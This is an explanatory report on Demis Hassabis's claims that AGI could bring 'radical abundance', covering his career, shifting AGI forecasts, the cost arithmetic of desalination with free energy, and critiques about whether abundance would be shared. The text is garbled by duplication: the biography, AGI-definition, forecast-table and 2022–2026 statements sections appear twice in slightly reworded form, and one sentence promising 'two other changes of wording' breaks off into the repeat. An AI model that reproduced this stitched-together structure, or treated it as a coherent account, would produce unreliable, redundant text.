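# Demis Hassabis on radical abundance and the need for a new philosophy of meaning

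## Who Demis Hassabis is and what he has said about life after AGI

Demis Hassabis is a British AI researcher who co-founded DeepMind, now Google's main AI laboratory, and shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Since at least 2022 he has argued that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with the full range of human mental abilities, could end the scarcity of energy and raw materials. He calls that state radical abundance. He also thinks it would leave people with the harder problem of how to live and what to live for, and he has called for great new philosophers to work on it. He has made this argument mostly in brief remarks in interviews.

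### Career and present post

Hassabis was a chess prodigy and worked in the video games industry in the 1990s. He studied at Cambridge, MIT and Harvard and earned a doctorate in neuroscience, according to CBS News' *What's next in artificial intelligence according to a tech visionary*, the written version of a 60 Minutes interview from April 2025. His doctoral research showed that patients with damage to the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory, had trouble picturing new scenes as well as recalling old ones. He founded DeepMind with Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman in 2010, according to Gizmodo. He sold it to Google in January 2014 after turning down a higher offer from Mark Zuckerberg, according to Fortune. The company began with programs that learned Atari games from the pixels on the screen. In 2016 its AlphaGo program beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. DeepMind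 then built AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. This work won Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper their share of the Nobel Prize.

In a conversation at Stanford that McDowell (2026) published, Hassabis recalled the founding plan he had pitched to puzzled investors in 2010, which was to solve intelligence first and then "use it to solve everything else". He meant building AGI and then using it to answer the big questions of science and medicine, though he now takes "everything else" to cover much more. He picked protein folding because he saw it as a root-node problem, his term for a problem whose solution opens the way to solving many others. He sees clean energy as another, and his claim about abundance extends the second step of the 2010 plan from science to the economy.

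Hassabis's role changed in the summer of 2026. In July he proposed a standards body for advanced AI in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, signing as chief executive of Google DeepMind and of Isomorphic Labs, a drug discovery company that came out of DeepMind. On 5 August, he and Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and its parent company, Alphabet, told staff in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* (Pichai and Hassabis, 2026) that Hassabis would become chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet while continuing to lead Isomorphic. Koray Kavukcuoglu, previously the lab's chief technology officer, now runs it as senior vice president and reports to Pichai.

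Nolan (2026) pointed out in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* that Kavukcuoglu did not inherit the chief executive's title. At the time, Google's next flagship model was months late and several senior researchers, including Jumper, had left. Peers, in *What Google's AI Shake-Up Means for Pichai Succession*, considered the change less significant because Kavukcuoglu had already been running the lab from day to day. Hassabis explained that he wanted "the time and space to focus on the big picture". He still speaks as a senior officer of a company that is building AGI and gains if people expect great things of it.

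### What he means by AGI, and when he expects it

In his July 2026 essay, Hassabis defines AGI as "a system that exhibits all the cognitive capabilities the brain has". He used nearly the same words in February 2025 on a panel in Paris with Dario Amodei, chief executive of rival Anthropic. In the transcript that Gee (2026) published in *Letters #314/315*, Hassabis said he uses the brain as the standard because the human mind is the only general intelligence anyone knows of.

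This is a higher bar than some of his competitors set. The industry commonly defines AGI as a system that does economically valuable work better or more cheaply than a person. In April 2025 Hassabis complained to Perrigo (2025), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*, that people had watered the term down, some of them to raise money. He proposed testing whether a system could have come up with general relativity from the information Einstein had. Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, calls this the Einstein Test. In Paris he had offered a second test, whether a system could invent a game as beautiful as Go rather than just play Go well. Both tests require the machine to find the question for itself. The definition matters to his other claims because a machine that could form new physical theories might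 deliver fusion power or new superconductors, while one that merely did office work at lower cost would not obviously do so.

Hassabis used to predict a later date for AGI than Amodei, who guessed 2026 or 2027 in Paris, but the gap has narrowed. In May 2026, Axios reported in *DeepMind CEO* that Hassabis had moved his date closer because he was increasingly confident that the industry had found the right technical path. AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, had begun to work.

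| When he spoke | Forecast | Years implied | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | 50% chance within five years | Even odds by about 2030 | Gee |
| April 2025 | Five to ten years | 2030 to 2035 | Perrigo; CBS News |
| January 2026 | Five to ten years | 2031 to 2036 | Gee |
| May 2026 | 2030, give or take a year | 2029 to 2031 | McDowell |
| May 2026 | Around 2030, possibly 2029 | 2029 or 2030 | Axios |
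| July 2026 | "A few short years" | No date | Hassabis |
| October 2026 | Two to three years | Late 2028 to late 2029 | Kanchwala |

The October figure comes from a Wall Street Journal interview. 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026), a Chinese account of the same interview that still gives his old job title, quotes him as saying that he keeps moving his estimate closer.

His forecast seems to have sped up partly because time has passed. In February 2025 he already gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by around 2030, and his latest forecast is only about a year earlier. The bigger change is that he no longer includes the possibility of it taking until the mid-2030s. His earlier figures are also not entirely consistent. In January 2026 he said his timeline was the same as a year before, yet a range of five to ten years from that month starts at about the date by which he had previously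 given AGI a 50% chance.

His more dramatic language is best not taken entirely at face value. In May 2026 he told Google's developer conference that people would one day realize they had been standing in "the foothills of the singularity". By "the singularity" he means the new era that AGI would open. He admitted to Axios that he had chosen such terms partly to provoke governments and economists into preparing.

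### The phrase "radical abundance"

In April 2025, Hassabis gave Perrigo his fullest definition of radical abundance. He described a world where resources are no longer zero-sum, so one person or country can have more energy, water or metal without another having less. He expects nearly free clean energy to make this possible. CBS News described radical abundance more broadly that month, as "the elimination of scarcity". Hassabis acknowledged to Perrigo that people would probably still want power, and that politics would have to deal with it.

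Eric Drexler, the American engineer who did much to popularise nanotechnology, had already used the phrase as the title of his 2013 book, *Radical Abundance*. Drexler expected abundance to come from machines that would assemble products with atomic precision, cheaply and from common materials. Hassabis's version starts with research, in which AGI helps scientists find new energy sources and materials. Cheap energy then lowers the cost of much else. He did not mention Drexler when he explained the term to Perrigo, and it is unclear whether he took it from the book.

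### The statements, from 2022 to 2026

Hassabis was already using the phrase "radical abundance" in November 2022, a few weeks before the release of ChatGPT, when Perrigo first interviewed him for TIME. He said that in a world of radical abundance "there should be less room for inequality", and he counted this among the good consequences of AGI. The resulting profile, *DeepMind's CEO Helped Take AI Mainstream. Now He's Urging Caution*, covers both DeepMind's work on nuclear fusion as a possible source of cheap power and his warnings about haste. In August 2024 he told the mathematician Hannah Fry on Google DeepMind's podcast that AI was overhyped in the short run and underrated in the long run, a view he repeated in Paris six months later.

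Hassabis gave a fuller account in April 2025. He told the correspondent Scott Pelley on 60 Minutes that AI might end disease within a decade and lead to radical abundance. He also described to Perrigo three problems, in an order he has kept to ever since. The technology comes first. If that goes well, the next problem is whether societies can distribute the gains fairly, and the last is a question of meaning and purpose, which he said "some great new philosophers" should already be working on. When Perrigo objected about distribution that abundance would seem to require a political revolution before anyone shared the wealth, Hassabis answered that he had not spent much time on the matter, though he probably should. He closed the interview by predicting a need for "a new philosophy of how to live".

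In or before April 2025, Hassabis also asked where the next great philosophers were, "the equivalent of Kant or Wittgenstein, or even Aristotle", and said that AGI and superintelligence would change the human condition. These words appear in a blog post of 16 April 2025, *Philosophers Needed to Navigate the AI Revolution* (2025), which names neither an interviewer nor an occasion. Judging by Gee's transcript, they do not come from the Paris panel, and the post appeared before TIME published its interview. Lisa Klaassen's essay for Engelsberg Ideas, *What Kant and Spinoza can teach us about AI*, has a similar quotation from Hassabis, "This would be the perfect time for a new Kant to arrive", but does not name the interview either. The idea matches what he told Perrigo, but the exact wording, with its three names, rests on a second-hand quotation until someone finds the recording.

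In a video interview that Wired (2025) released in June, Hassabis weighed the promise of new cures and energy sources against the danger that the first AI systems might have the wrong values or be unsafe. In August he told Steve Rose of the Guardian that the change would be ten times bigger than the Industrial Revolution and perhaps ten times faster, a comparison he has often repeated since.

By January 2026, meaning had become a bigger worry for Hassabis. When Perrigo had asked him earlier what kept him awake, he had named international standards and cooperation between companies. At the World Economic Forum in Davos, on a second panel with Amodei, he discussed the economics of a post-scarcity world, where most goods cost almost nothing to make. He then raised "even bigger questions than that which keep me up right now", about meaning, purpose and what happens to the human condition. He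 was fairly optimistic, and expected people to find meaning in activities such as art, extreme sports and exploring the stars, but said that what happens after AGI would be "uncharted territory", according to the World Economic Forum's transcript. In Davos he also recorded an interview with Alyson Shontell, Fortune's editor-in-chief. Meaning in the age of AI came up again that year in a live podcast with the journalist Alex Kantrowitz (Kantrowitz, in *Inside Google DeepMind's AI Strategy*).

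The Stanford conversation, with the university's president Jonathan Levin, took place in May 2026, and McDowell published it on 18 June. Hassabis told the students that humanity was heading for its first non-zero-sum world, and that no economic system tried so far would suit it because all of them were designed for scarcity. He said economics needed another Keynes, and that the "even harder question" of what is virtuous and what gives meaning and purpose would come afterwards and take "lots of great philosophers". He now promised to "do my bit" to spread the benefits, which is quite different from his admission to Perrigo a year earlier, but he still proposed no mechanism.

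Hassabis does not mention philosophers in the July essay. He lists the same questions in the same order, new economic models first and then values, meaning, purpose and the human condition, but he writes that technologists cannot settle them alone and that they require "every part of society to come together". He has not withdrawn his earlier appeal to philosophers, and a call for a new Kant might have seemed out of place in a policy proposal for a wide audience. The group of people he wants to hear from has also widened gradually. He wanted economists to do more as early as April 2025, and at Stanford, two months before the essay, he called for both philosophers and all parts of society in a single talk.

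Two other changes of wording seem to me more telling than that one.

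## Who Demis Hassabis is and what he has said about life after AGI

Demis Hassabis is a British AI researcher who co-founded DeepMind, now Google's main AI laboratory, and shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Since at least 2022 he has argued that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with the full range of human mental abilities, could end the scarcity of energy and raw materials, a state he calls radical abundance. He thinks this would leave people with the harder problem of how to live and what to live for, and he has asked for great new philosophers to work on it. He has made this argument mostly in interviews, a few sentences at a time.

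### Career and present post

Hassabis was a chess prodigy and worked in the video games industry in the 1990s. He studied at Cambridge, MIT and Harvard and earned a doctorate in neuroscience, according to CBS News' *What's next in artificial intelligence according to a tech visionary*, the written version of an April 2025 60 Minutes interview. His doctoral research showed that patients with damage to the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory, had trouble picturing new scenes as well as recalling old ones. He founded DeepMind with Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman in 2010, according to Gizmodo. He sold it to Google in January 2014, and Fortune reports that he turned down a higher offer from Mark Zuckerberg. The company began with programs that learned to play Atari games from the pixels on the screen. In 2016 its AlphaGo program beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of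 the board game Go. DeepMind then developed AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper won their share of the Nobel Prize for this work.

In a conversation at Stanford that McDowell (2026) published, Hassabis recalled the founding plan he had put to puzzled investors in 2010: first solve intelligence, then "use it to solve everything else". Solving intelligence meant building AGI. "Everything else" meant the big questions of science and medicine, though he now takes the phrase to cover much more. He picked protein folding because he saw it as a root-node problem, his term for a problem whose solution helps solve many others. Clean energy is another. His claim about abundance extends the second step of the plan from science to the economy.

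Hassabis's role changed in the summer of 2026. In July he signed *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, his proposal for a standards body for advanced AI, as chief executive of Google DeepMind and of Isomorphic Labs, a drug discovery company that came out of DeepMind. On 5 August, he and Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and its parent company Alphabet, told staff in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* (Pichai and Hassabis, 2026) that Hassabis would become chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet while continuing to lead Isomorphic. Koray Kavukcuoglu, previously Google DeepMind's chief technology officer, now runs the lab as senior vice president and reports to Pichai.

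Nolan (2026) pointed out in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* that Kavukcuoglu did not inherit the title of chief executive. At the time, Google's next flagship model was months late and several senior researchers, including Jumper, had left. In *What Google's AI Shake-Up Means for Pichai Succession*, Peers considered the change less significant because Kavukcuoglu had already been running the lab day to day. Hassabis explained that he wanted "the time and space to focus on the big picture". He still speaks as a senior officer of a company that is building AGI and benefits if people expect great things of AGI.

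### What he means by AGI, and when he expects it

In his July 2026 essay, Hassabis defines AGI as "a system that exhibits all the cognitive capabilities the brain has". He used nearly the same words in February 2025 on a panel in Paris with Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the rival company Anthropic. In the transcript that Gee (2026) published in *Letters #314/315*, he said he uses the human brain as the standard because the human mind is the only general intelligence anyone knows of.

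This is a higher bar than some of his competitors set. A common definition in the industry is a system that does economically valuable work better or more cheaply than a person. In April 2025 Hassabis complained to Perrigo (2025), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*, that people had watered the term down, some of them perhaps to raise money. He proposed testing whether a system could have come up with general relativity from the information Einstein had. Kanchwala (2026) reported in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* that he was still proposing this test in October 2026, by then under the name "Einstein Test". In Paris he had offered a second test, whether a system could invent a game as beautiful as Go. Both tests require the machine to come up with something new for itself. The definition matters to his other claims because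 a machine that merely did office work at lower cost would not obviously deliver fusion power or new superconductors, while one that could form new physical theories might.

Hassabis used to predict a later date for AGI than Amodei, who guessed 2026 or 2027 in Paris. Hassabis has since moved his date closer. Axios reported in *DeepMind CEO* in May 2026 that he attributed the change to growing confidence that the industry had found the right technical path. By then, AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, had begun to work.

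| When he spoke | Forecast | Years implied | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | 50% chance within five years | Even odds by about 2030 | Gee |
| April 2025 | Five to ten years | 2030 to 2035 | Perrigo; CBS News |
| January 2026 | Five to ten years | 2031 to 2036 | Gee |
| May 2026 | 2030, give or take a year | 2029 to 2031 | McDowell |
| May 2026 | Around 2030, possibly 2029 | 2029 or 2030 | Axios |
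| July 2026 | "A few short years" | No date | Hassabis |
| October 2026 | Two to three years | Late 2028 to late 2029 | Kanchwala |

The October figure comes from a Wall Street Journal interview. 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026), a Chinese account of the interview that still gives his old job title, quotes him as saying he keeps moving his estimate closer.

His forecast seems to have shortened partly because time has passed. In February 2025 he already gave even odds of AGI by around 2030, and his latest forecast is about a year earlier. The bigger change is that he no longer includes the possibility of waiting until the mid-2030s. His earlier figures are also not fully consistent. In January 2026 he said his timeline was the same as a year before, yet a range of five to ten years from that month starts around the date by which he had previously put the chance at 50%.

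His more dramatic language calls for some caution. In May 2026 he told Google's developer conference that people would one day see they had been standing in "the foothills of the singularity". By "singularity" he means the new era that AGI would open. He admitted to Axios that he chose such terms partly to provoke governments and economists into preparing.

### The phrase "radical abundance"

Hassabis told Perrigo in April 2025 that radical abundance is a world where resources are no longer zero-sum, meaning that one person or country can have more energy, water or metal without another having less. He expects nearly free clean energy to make this possible. His definition is narrower than the one CBS News gave that month, "the elimination of scarcity". Hassabis acknowledged to Perrigo that people would probably still want power, and that politics would have to deal with that desire.

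Eric Drexler, the American engineer who did much to popularise nanotechnology, had already used the phrase as the title of his 2013 book *Radical Abundance*. Drexler expected abundance to come from machines that would assemble products with atomic precision, cheaply and from common materials. In Hassabis's version, it starts with research. AGI helps scientists find new energy sources and materials, and cheap energy then lowers the cost of much else. Hassabis did not mention Drexler when he explained the term to Perrigo, and it is unclear whether he took it from the book.

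### The statements, from 2022 to 2026

Hassabis was already using the phrase in November 2022, a few weeks before the release of ChatGPT, in an interview with Perrigo for TIME. In a world of radical abundance, he said, "there should be less room for inequality", which he counted among the good consequences of AGI. The resulting profile, *DeepMind's CEO Helped Take AI Mainstream. Now He's Urging Caution*, covers DeepMind's work on nuclear fusion as a possible source of cheap power. In August 2024 he told the mathematician Hannah Fry on Google DeepMind's own podcast that AI was overhyped in the short run and underrated in the long run, a view he repeated in Paris six months later.

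Hassabis gave a fuller version in two interviews in April 2025. He told Scott Pelley on 60 Minutes that the end of disease might be within reach in a decade, and that AI could lead to radical abundance. He told Perrigo that the first problem is the technology, and that if that goes well, the next is whether societies can distribute the gains fairly. After that comes a question of meaning and purpose, for which "some great new philosophers" should already be at work. He has kept to this order ever since. He closed the interview by predicting a need for "a new philosophy of how to live". When Perrigo objected that abundance would seem to require a political revolution before anyone shared the wealth, Hassabis answered that he had not spent much time on the matter, though he probably should.

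Hassabis also asked where the next great philosophers were, "the equivalent of Kant or Wittgenstein, or even Aristotle", and said that AGI and superintelligence would change the human condition, according to the blog post *Philosophers Needed to Navigate the AI Revolution* (16 April 2025). The post does not include the interviewer's name or the occasion. Judging by Gee's transcript, the words do not come from the Paris panel, and the post appeared before TIME published its interview. In Engelsberg Ideas' *What Kant and Spinoza can teach us about AI*, Lisa Klaassen quotes a similar remark, "This would be the perfect time for a new Kant to arrive", also without naming the interview. The idea matches what Hassabis told Perrigo, but the exact wording in the blog post is known only second-hand.

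In June, Wired (2025) released a video interview in which Hassabis contrasted the promise of new cures and energy sources with the danger that the first AI systems might have the wrong values or be unsafe. In August, he told Steve Rose of the Guardian that the change would be ten times bigger than the Industrial Revolution and perhaps ten times faster, a comparison he repeated at Stanford and in the July 2026 essay.

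By January 2026 Hassabis had become more worried about meaning. When Perrigo had earlier asked what kept him awake, he named international standards and cooperation. At the World Economic Forum in Davos, on a second panel with Amodei, he discussed the economics of a post-scarcity world, where most goods cost almost nothing to make. He then raised meaning, purpose and what happens to the human condition, which he called "even bigger questions than that which keep me up right now". He was fairly cheerful and expected people to find meaning in activities such as art, extreme sports and exploring the stars, but said that what happens after AGI would be "uncharted territory", according to the Forum's transcript. In Davos he also spoke with Alyson Shontell, Fortune's editor-in-chief, about his career and company. He discussed meaning again early that year in *Inside Google DeepMind's AI Strategy*,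 a live podcast interview with Kantrowitz.

Hassabis spoke with Stanford's president, Jonathan Levin, at the university in May 2026, although McDowell published the conversation on 18 June. He told the students that humanity was heading for its first non-zero-sum world, and that probably no economic system yet tried would suit it because all of them developed under scarcity. He said economics needed another Keynes. The "even harder question" after that was what is virtuous and what gives meaning and purpose, and answering it would take "lots of great philosophers". He now promised to "do my bit" to spread the benefits, which was quite different from his admission to Perrigo a year earlier, but he still proposed no mechanism.

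Hassabis no longer mentions philosophers in the July essay. He lists the same questions in the same order, new economic models first and then values, meaning, purpose and the human condition, but he writes that technologists cannot settle them alone and that the task requires "every part of society to come together". The omission may mean little, because at Stanford two months earlier he had called for both philosophers and all parts of society in a single talk, and as early as April 2025 he wanted economists to do more. The essay is also a policy proposal, where a plea for a new Kant might have looked odd. He has gradually widened the group of people he wants to hear from, without withdrawing his earlier appeal to philosophers.

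Hassabis has become less confident in his predictions. In 2025 he told Perrigo, "I can tell you what's going to happen technologically", and predicted radical abundance if people did it right. At Stanford he criticised other AI leaders for being far too certain. In the essay he writes that "nobody in the world knows for sure what is going to happen" and describes abundance as something humanity "could even reach". He doesn't use the phrase "radical abundance" there, but writes of an era of abundance and a post-scarcity world, which mean much the same thing.

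In September 2026 Hassabis, Legg and James Manyika, Google's president of research, labs, technology and society, launched the DeepMind Institute, a platform for essays and debate on AGI (Constantin, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*). Legg is its managing editor. Contributors will come from Google DeepMind, the rest of Google and the wider research community, and the institute says their essays should not be read as Google's official view.

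## How AGI is supposed to end scarcity

Hassabis bases his case for radical abundance on a chain of causes that starts with physics research and ends with people having less to fight over. He set it out to Perrigo in April 2025 and to the journalist Steven Levy that June, in WIRED's *Demis Hassabis On The Future of Work in the Age of AI* (2025).

### The chain, link by link

First, AI helps scientists develop nuclear fusion, much better batteries and new superconductors. Fusion releases energy by joining light atomic nuclei, as the Sun does, and superconductors carry electricity without losing any of it as heat. Hassabis linked the three with "and/or" when he spoke to Perrigo. Only fusion would generate power, but batteries and superconductors would store and carry power from other sources, including today's solar panels, so the argument could hold even if fusion fails.

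Energy then costs "basically zero" and is clean. Countries short of water can desalinate seawater, which Hassabis described as "just energy and sea water". The same energy can split water into hydrogen and oxygen for rocket fuel. Cheap fuel makes it easier to reach space and the metals in asteroids, although he said the infrastructure for mining them would take decades to build. Once energy, water and metals are plentiful, competition for resources stops being zero-sum. Hassabis considers that competition a major source of war and inequality.

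Hassabis calls the problems at the start of the chain root-node problems. In computer science, the root node is the point from which all the branches of a tree diagram grow. His existing example is AlphaFold, which he said in Fortune's *How Demis Hassabis is leading Google through an innovator's dilemma* (2026) has predicted the structures of some 200 million proteins, with more than three million researchers using the results. Energy is a root-node problem only if its price is what holds back solutions to the other problems. Water is the example he has worked out most fully, and there are good figures for it.

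### What free energy would do for the price of water

Most new desalination plants use reverse osmosis, in which pumps force seawater through a membrane that holds back the salt. This takes about 2.5 to 6 kilowatt-hours (kWh) of electricity per cubic metre (1,000 litres), according to the International Energy Agency's *Wired for water*. Ritchie writes in *How much energy does desalinisation use?* that it took around 20 kWh in the 1970s and that the theoretical minimum is about 1 kWh. She calculates that at 3.5 kWh, supplying everyone on Earth with the World Health Organization's minimum of 50 litres a day would take 1.7% of the world's electricity.

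The table breaks down the typical costs of a reverse osmosis plant, using figures from the World Bank's *The Role of Desalination in an Increasingly Water-Scarce World* (2019). A second column sets the price of energy to zero.

| Cost per cubic metre | Typical plant | With free energy |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | $0.22 | $0.00 |
| Paying off the plant | $0.32 | $0.32 |
| Membranes and filters | $0.04 | $0.04 |
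| Chemicals | $0.02 | $0.02 |
| Disposal of brine and other waste | $0.02 | $0.02 |
| Labour, maintenance, monitoring and other running costs | $0.10 | $0.10 |
| Total | $0.72 | $0.50 |

Free energy would therefore make the water about 30% cheaper. Ritchie similarly puts energy's share of the cost at around a third, and the Kleinman Center for Energy Policy's *Sea Change* puts it at 35%, with another 35% for capital. The yearly bill for a person using 50 litres a day would fall from about $13 to about $9, based on the World Bank's figures.

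The largest remaining cost is the plant itself, and it depends heavily on interest rates. The World Bank's figure assumes repayment over 25 years at 5% interest. At 8%, paying off the same plant would cost about $0.42 per cubic metre instead of $0.32, which would cancel nearly half the saving from free energy. Ritchie thinks raising the capital up front will probably be the biggest barrier in many countries.

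These costs also exclude moving the water from the plant. Free electricity would run the pumps that send it inland, but someone would still have to pay for the pipes. Disposing of brine, the very salty water left over, makes up only 3% of the total cost, but brine can damage marine life if operators handle it badly, and more desalination means more of it.

Desalination in Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates comes close to a real test of Hassabis's idea. Bids to supply the water fell from nearly $1.00 per cubic metre to below $0.30, according to S&P Global's *Water Scarcity in the Middle East* (2022), which attributes the fall to cheaper membranes as well as cheaper power. This supports Hassabis's view that energy matters. The report puts the price of renewable electricity in Saudi Arabia at close to one cent per kWh. But a plant that paid one cent per kWh and used 3.5 kWh per cubic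 metre would spend only about 3.5 cents on energy, so free power would hardly change the price of its water.

Farming, which accounts for about 70% of the fresh water people withdraw, is a harder case than household supply. Ritchie estimates that a kilogram of wheat takes around 650 litres of water and sells for about $0.22. At $0.50 per cubic metre, the World Bank price with free energy, the water alone would cost about $0.33. Even at the Gulf price of $0.30, it would cost nearly as much as the wheat sells for. Free energy could make drinking water cheap almost anywhere near a coast, but it would not let a dry country grow its staple crops with desalinated seawater at today's food prices.

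Very rich countries are no longer the only ones that can afford desalination, contrary to what Hassabis told Levy. Morocco got a quarter of its drinking water from desalination in 2025 and plans to reach 60% by 2030, according to the IEA. Control of a river might matter much less, as Hassabis also expected, but desalination plants are targets too. After fighting broke out in the Middle East in February 2026, an attack on a plant on the Iranian island of Qeshm affected the water supply of 30 villages, and a strike in Bahrain damaged another.

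The same arithmetic applies to other goods. If energy makes up 30% of a product's cost, free energy can lower the price by at most 30%, provided everything else stays the same. Energy's share varies by product. Splitting water into hydrogen and oxygen takes far more electricity per litre than removing the salt, so free energy would help more with Hassabis's rocket fuel than with his drinking water, though it would not cover the cost of the rocket.

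His best reply is that other costs would fall too. Steel, cement and membranes take energy to make, so they would become cheaper, and AGI might design better desalination plants and robots might build them. The World Bank expected the best plants to produce water for $0.30 to $0.50 within 20 years, down from $0.80 to $1.20 in 2016, helped by more productive membranes and construction costs that would fall by more than half. Such advances could lower the cost of water more than free power would. They make abundance more plausible, but they also make energy only one of several things it depends on, and the phrase "just energy and sea water" leaves out most of the cost.

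### How fast the links are moving

Hassabis has given several timelines for the later steps. He told Perrigo that the optimistic view of the world in ten years included "traveling the stars", but also that asteroid mining would need decades of building. He told Levy that if the next period went well, people would begin to colonize the galaxy "in the next 20, 30 years", or about 2045 to 2055. He also told Levy that even after AGI arrives, its effects might take "another decade plus" to reach factories and the rest of the physical world. If AGI came around 2029, as his latest forecast allows, the large material changes would come around 2040 or later with that lag.

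Fusion is still at the stage of test machines. In 2022 DeepMind and physicists in Lausanne showed that a program trained by trial and error could control the magnets that hold a fusion reactor's hot gas in place. In October 2025 Google DeepMind announced that it would work with Commonwealth Fusion Systems, an American company building a test reactor called SPARC. Commonwealth has said it plans to open its first power station in the early 2030s. A working station would not make electricity free, even though fusion fuel is cheap. Sunlight is free, but solar power still costs money because someone has to pay for the panels and the wires.

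Medicine is further along, and it is the field Hassabis has the most direct experience in. He told Perrigo that AI might cure "maybe all diseases" in ten years or more. He told Fortune that getting from a target in the body to a drug on the market takes ten years on average, and that only about 10% of drugs succeed. His company Isomorphic Labs had 17 drug programmes under way in early 2026. Some of its cancer drugs were in preclinical tests, and he hoped to move towards trials in people by the end of the year.

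Another company, Insilico Medicine, has got further with rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring that it designed using generative AI. In 2025, the journal Nature Medicine published the results of the drug's Phase 2a trial, an early test in patients.

Hassabis says that searching for a drug by computer is hundreds or thousands of times more efficient than searching in a laboratory. He doesn't claim the same for human trials, which he accepts as necessary. Solving the structure of proteins was his model example of a root-node problem, yet he describes it as only a small part of drug discovery. AlphaFold removed one obstacle, but researchers still face others, much as a water company with free energy would still have to pay for its plant.

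The economy as a whole shows even less sign of abundance so far, according to Alex Imas, Google DeepMind's own director of AGI economics. AI agents can do exponentially more than before, but the broader economy seems "almost remarkably unchanged", Imas wrote when he introduced *How and when does AGI transform the economy?* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026). The paper attributes this mismatch partly to what researchers measure. Most tests measure competence, meaning how well one agent performs a skill such as coding. Firms also depend on coordination, meaning how well many agents work together, and few tests track it. The economist Ronald Coase argued that a firm stops growing when organising more work inside it costs more than buying the work from outside. If AI agents coordinated well enough, that limit might no longer hold and firms could grow far larger. Imas expects the effects to appear in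 wages before employment or market structure.

None of this refutes Hassabis, who was describing a world after AGI and expects a lag even then. He and someone who thought the whole idea mistaken would both expect the economy to have changed little by 2026, so the lack of change cannot yet settle the matter. The drug timetable is more informative. A treatment that entered the ten-year process today would reach patients in about 2036, and ending all disease within a decade would require most of that process to shrink, including the time spent waiting to see what happens to patients.

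### Whether abundance would be shared

Levy doubted that a shortage of goods was the real problem. He told Hassabis that people already had "an unbelievable abundance" but did not distribute it fairly. They also knew roughly how to deal with climate change but were not doing it, and some refused vaccines that already existed.

Hassabis agreed about the climate. He said the known remedies require sacrifices, which people refuse to make because they see life on a finite planet as a zero-sum game. He had told Perrigo that he did not expect countries to act together quickly enough, so only new technology would solve the problem. This is a reasonable answer for the climate, because a cheap, clean power source needs much less cooperation than rationing.

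It works less well for poverty. Ritchie estimates that enough desalinated drinking water for one person costs about $2.30 a year. Richer countries could already pay that for everyone who lacks clean water, which is Levy's point. Hassabis told Levy that a fair division was "what should happen" and that it would become more likely once people felt that supplies were almost limitless. He hoped to enlist philosophers and social scientists to help bring about that change of outlook. He offered no evidence, from today's rich countries or elsewhere, that plenty makes people more willing to share.

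Perrigo reminded Hassabis of his 2022 remark about inequality and objected that some people would still control the wealth while others would have none. When Hassabis brought up asteroids, Perrigo replied that someone could make a fortune by mining them, and that "land is finite". Hassabis conceded that many things are finite today, but said he was describing a world that was no longer zero-sum "at least from a resource perspective". He said such a world would probably need a new political philosophy.

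Perrigo has the stronger argument here, because a world can stop being zero-sum and become more unequal at the same time. Suppose one person has 10 units of wealth and another has 1. If the first goes to 1,000 and the second to 2, both are richer, but the first has gone from 10 times as rich as the second to 500 times as rich. Hassabis can fairly claim that the poorer person may no longer go thirsty, and that one old motive for taking things by force has weakened. Those would be enormous gains, but they concern poverty and conflict, and his 2022 remark was about inequality.

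Some land is also what economists call a positional good, meaning that its value depends on other people not having it. More production cannot give everyone the best site on a beach, just as it cannot give everyone the top place in a ranking. If ten families want the same beach house and all their incomes double, the price will probably double and the same family will buy it. Cheap energy and water would help a little by making more places pleasant to live in, such as deserts near a coast, but some sites would still be better than others. As food, power and manufactured goods became cheaper, people would have more money to outbid each other for whatever remained scarce.

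New technology can also create new things to own, including the asteroid mines and the AI systems. The sociologist James Hughes shares Hassabis's enthusiasm for a post-scarcity world but worries about who will control the machines that produce it. In *Technoprogressivism as 21st-Century Social Democracy*, Hughes (2026) argues that without democratic pressure and regulation, innovation "inevitably concentrates power" and makes inequality worse. He wants everyone to share the benefits as public goods, and he rejects the belief that technology developed for profit is automatically beneficial.

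Hassabis qualifies that belief, always adding that society has to get things right. But when Levy asked whether profit-making companies should lead the work, he answered that capitalism and Western democracy had so far proved the best drivers of progress. He said economics, and even the notions of value and money, would change after AGI. Hughes wants the rules of ownership settled before then, and his case is stronger on this point, because owners already rich from AGI would have the means and motive to resist new rules, and workers might by then have lost much of their bargaining power.

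### "Economic policy for AGI"

Hassabis told both interviewers that economists should be working harder on this, and some of his colleagues now are. In *Economic Policy for AGI*, an essay for the DeepMind Institute, Jacobs and Imas (2026) assess eleven policies that governments could use to manage the disruption. They judge each policy by four criteria: whether it gives people agency and democratic power, whether it protects their welfare and makes them more resilient, whether a government could carry it out, and whether it would hold up across different economic futures. The last criterion matters because nobody knows how much work AI will replace. A retraining scheme might suit an economy in which some jobs disappear and others grow, but be of little use in one where machines do nearly everything.

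A Google DeepMind research paper with the same title, *Economic Policy for AGI*, covers 24 measures in employment, welfare and taxation. Its scenarios range from mild disruption to a theoretical end point with no human labour. The researchers used an automated evaluation with multiple software agents, so the results depend on how well those agents judge policy and are weaker evidence than a trial with real households. The paper recommends a phased "least regret" strategy, one that should do reasonably well whatever happens. The strategy relies mainly on a negative income tax, supported by targeted industrial policy.

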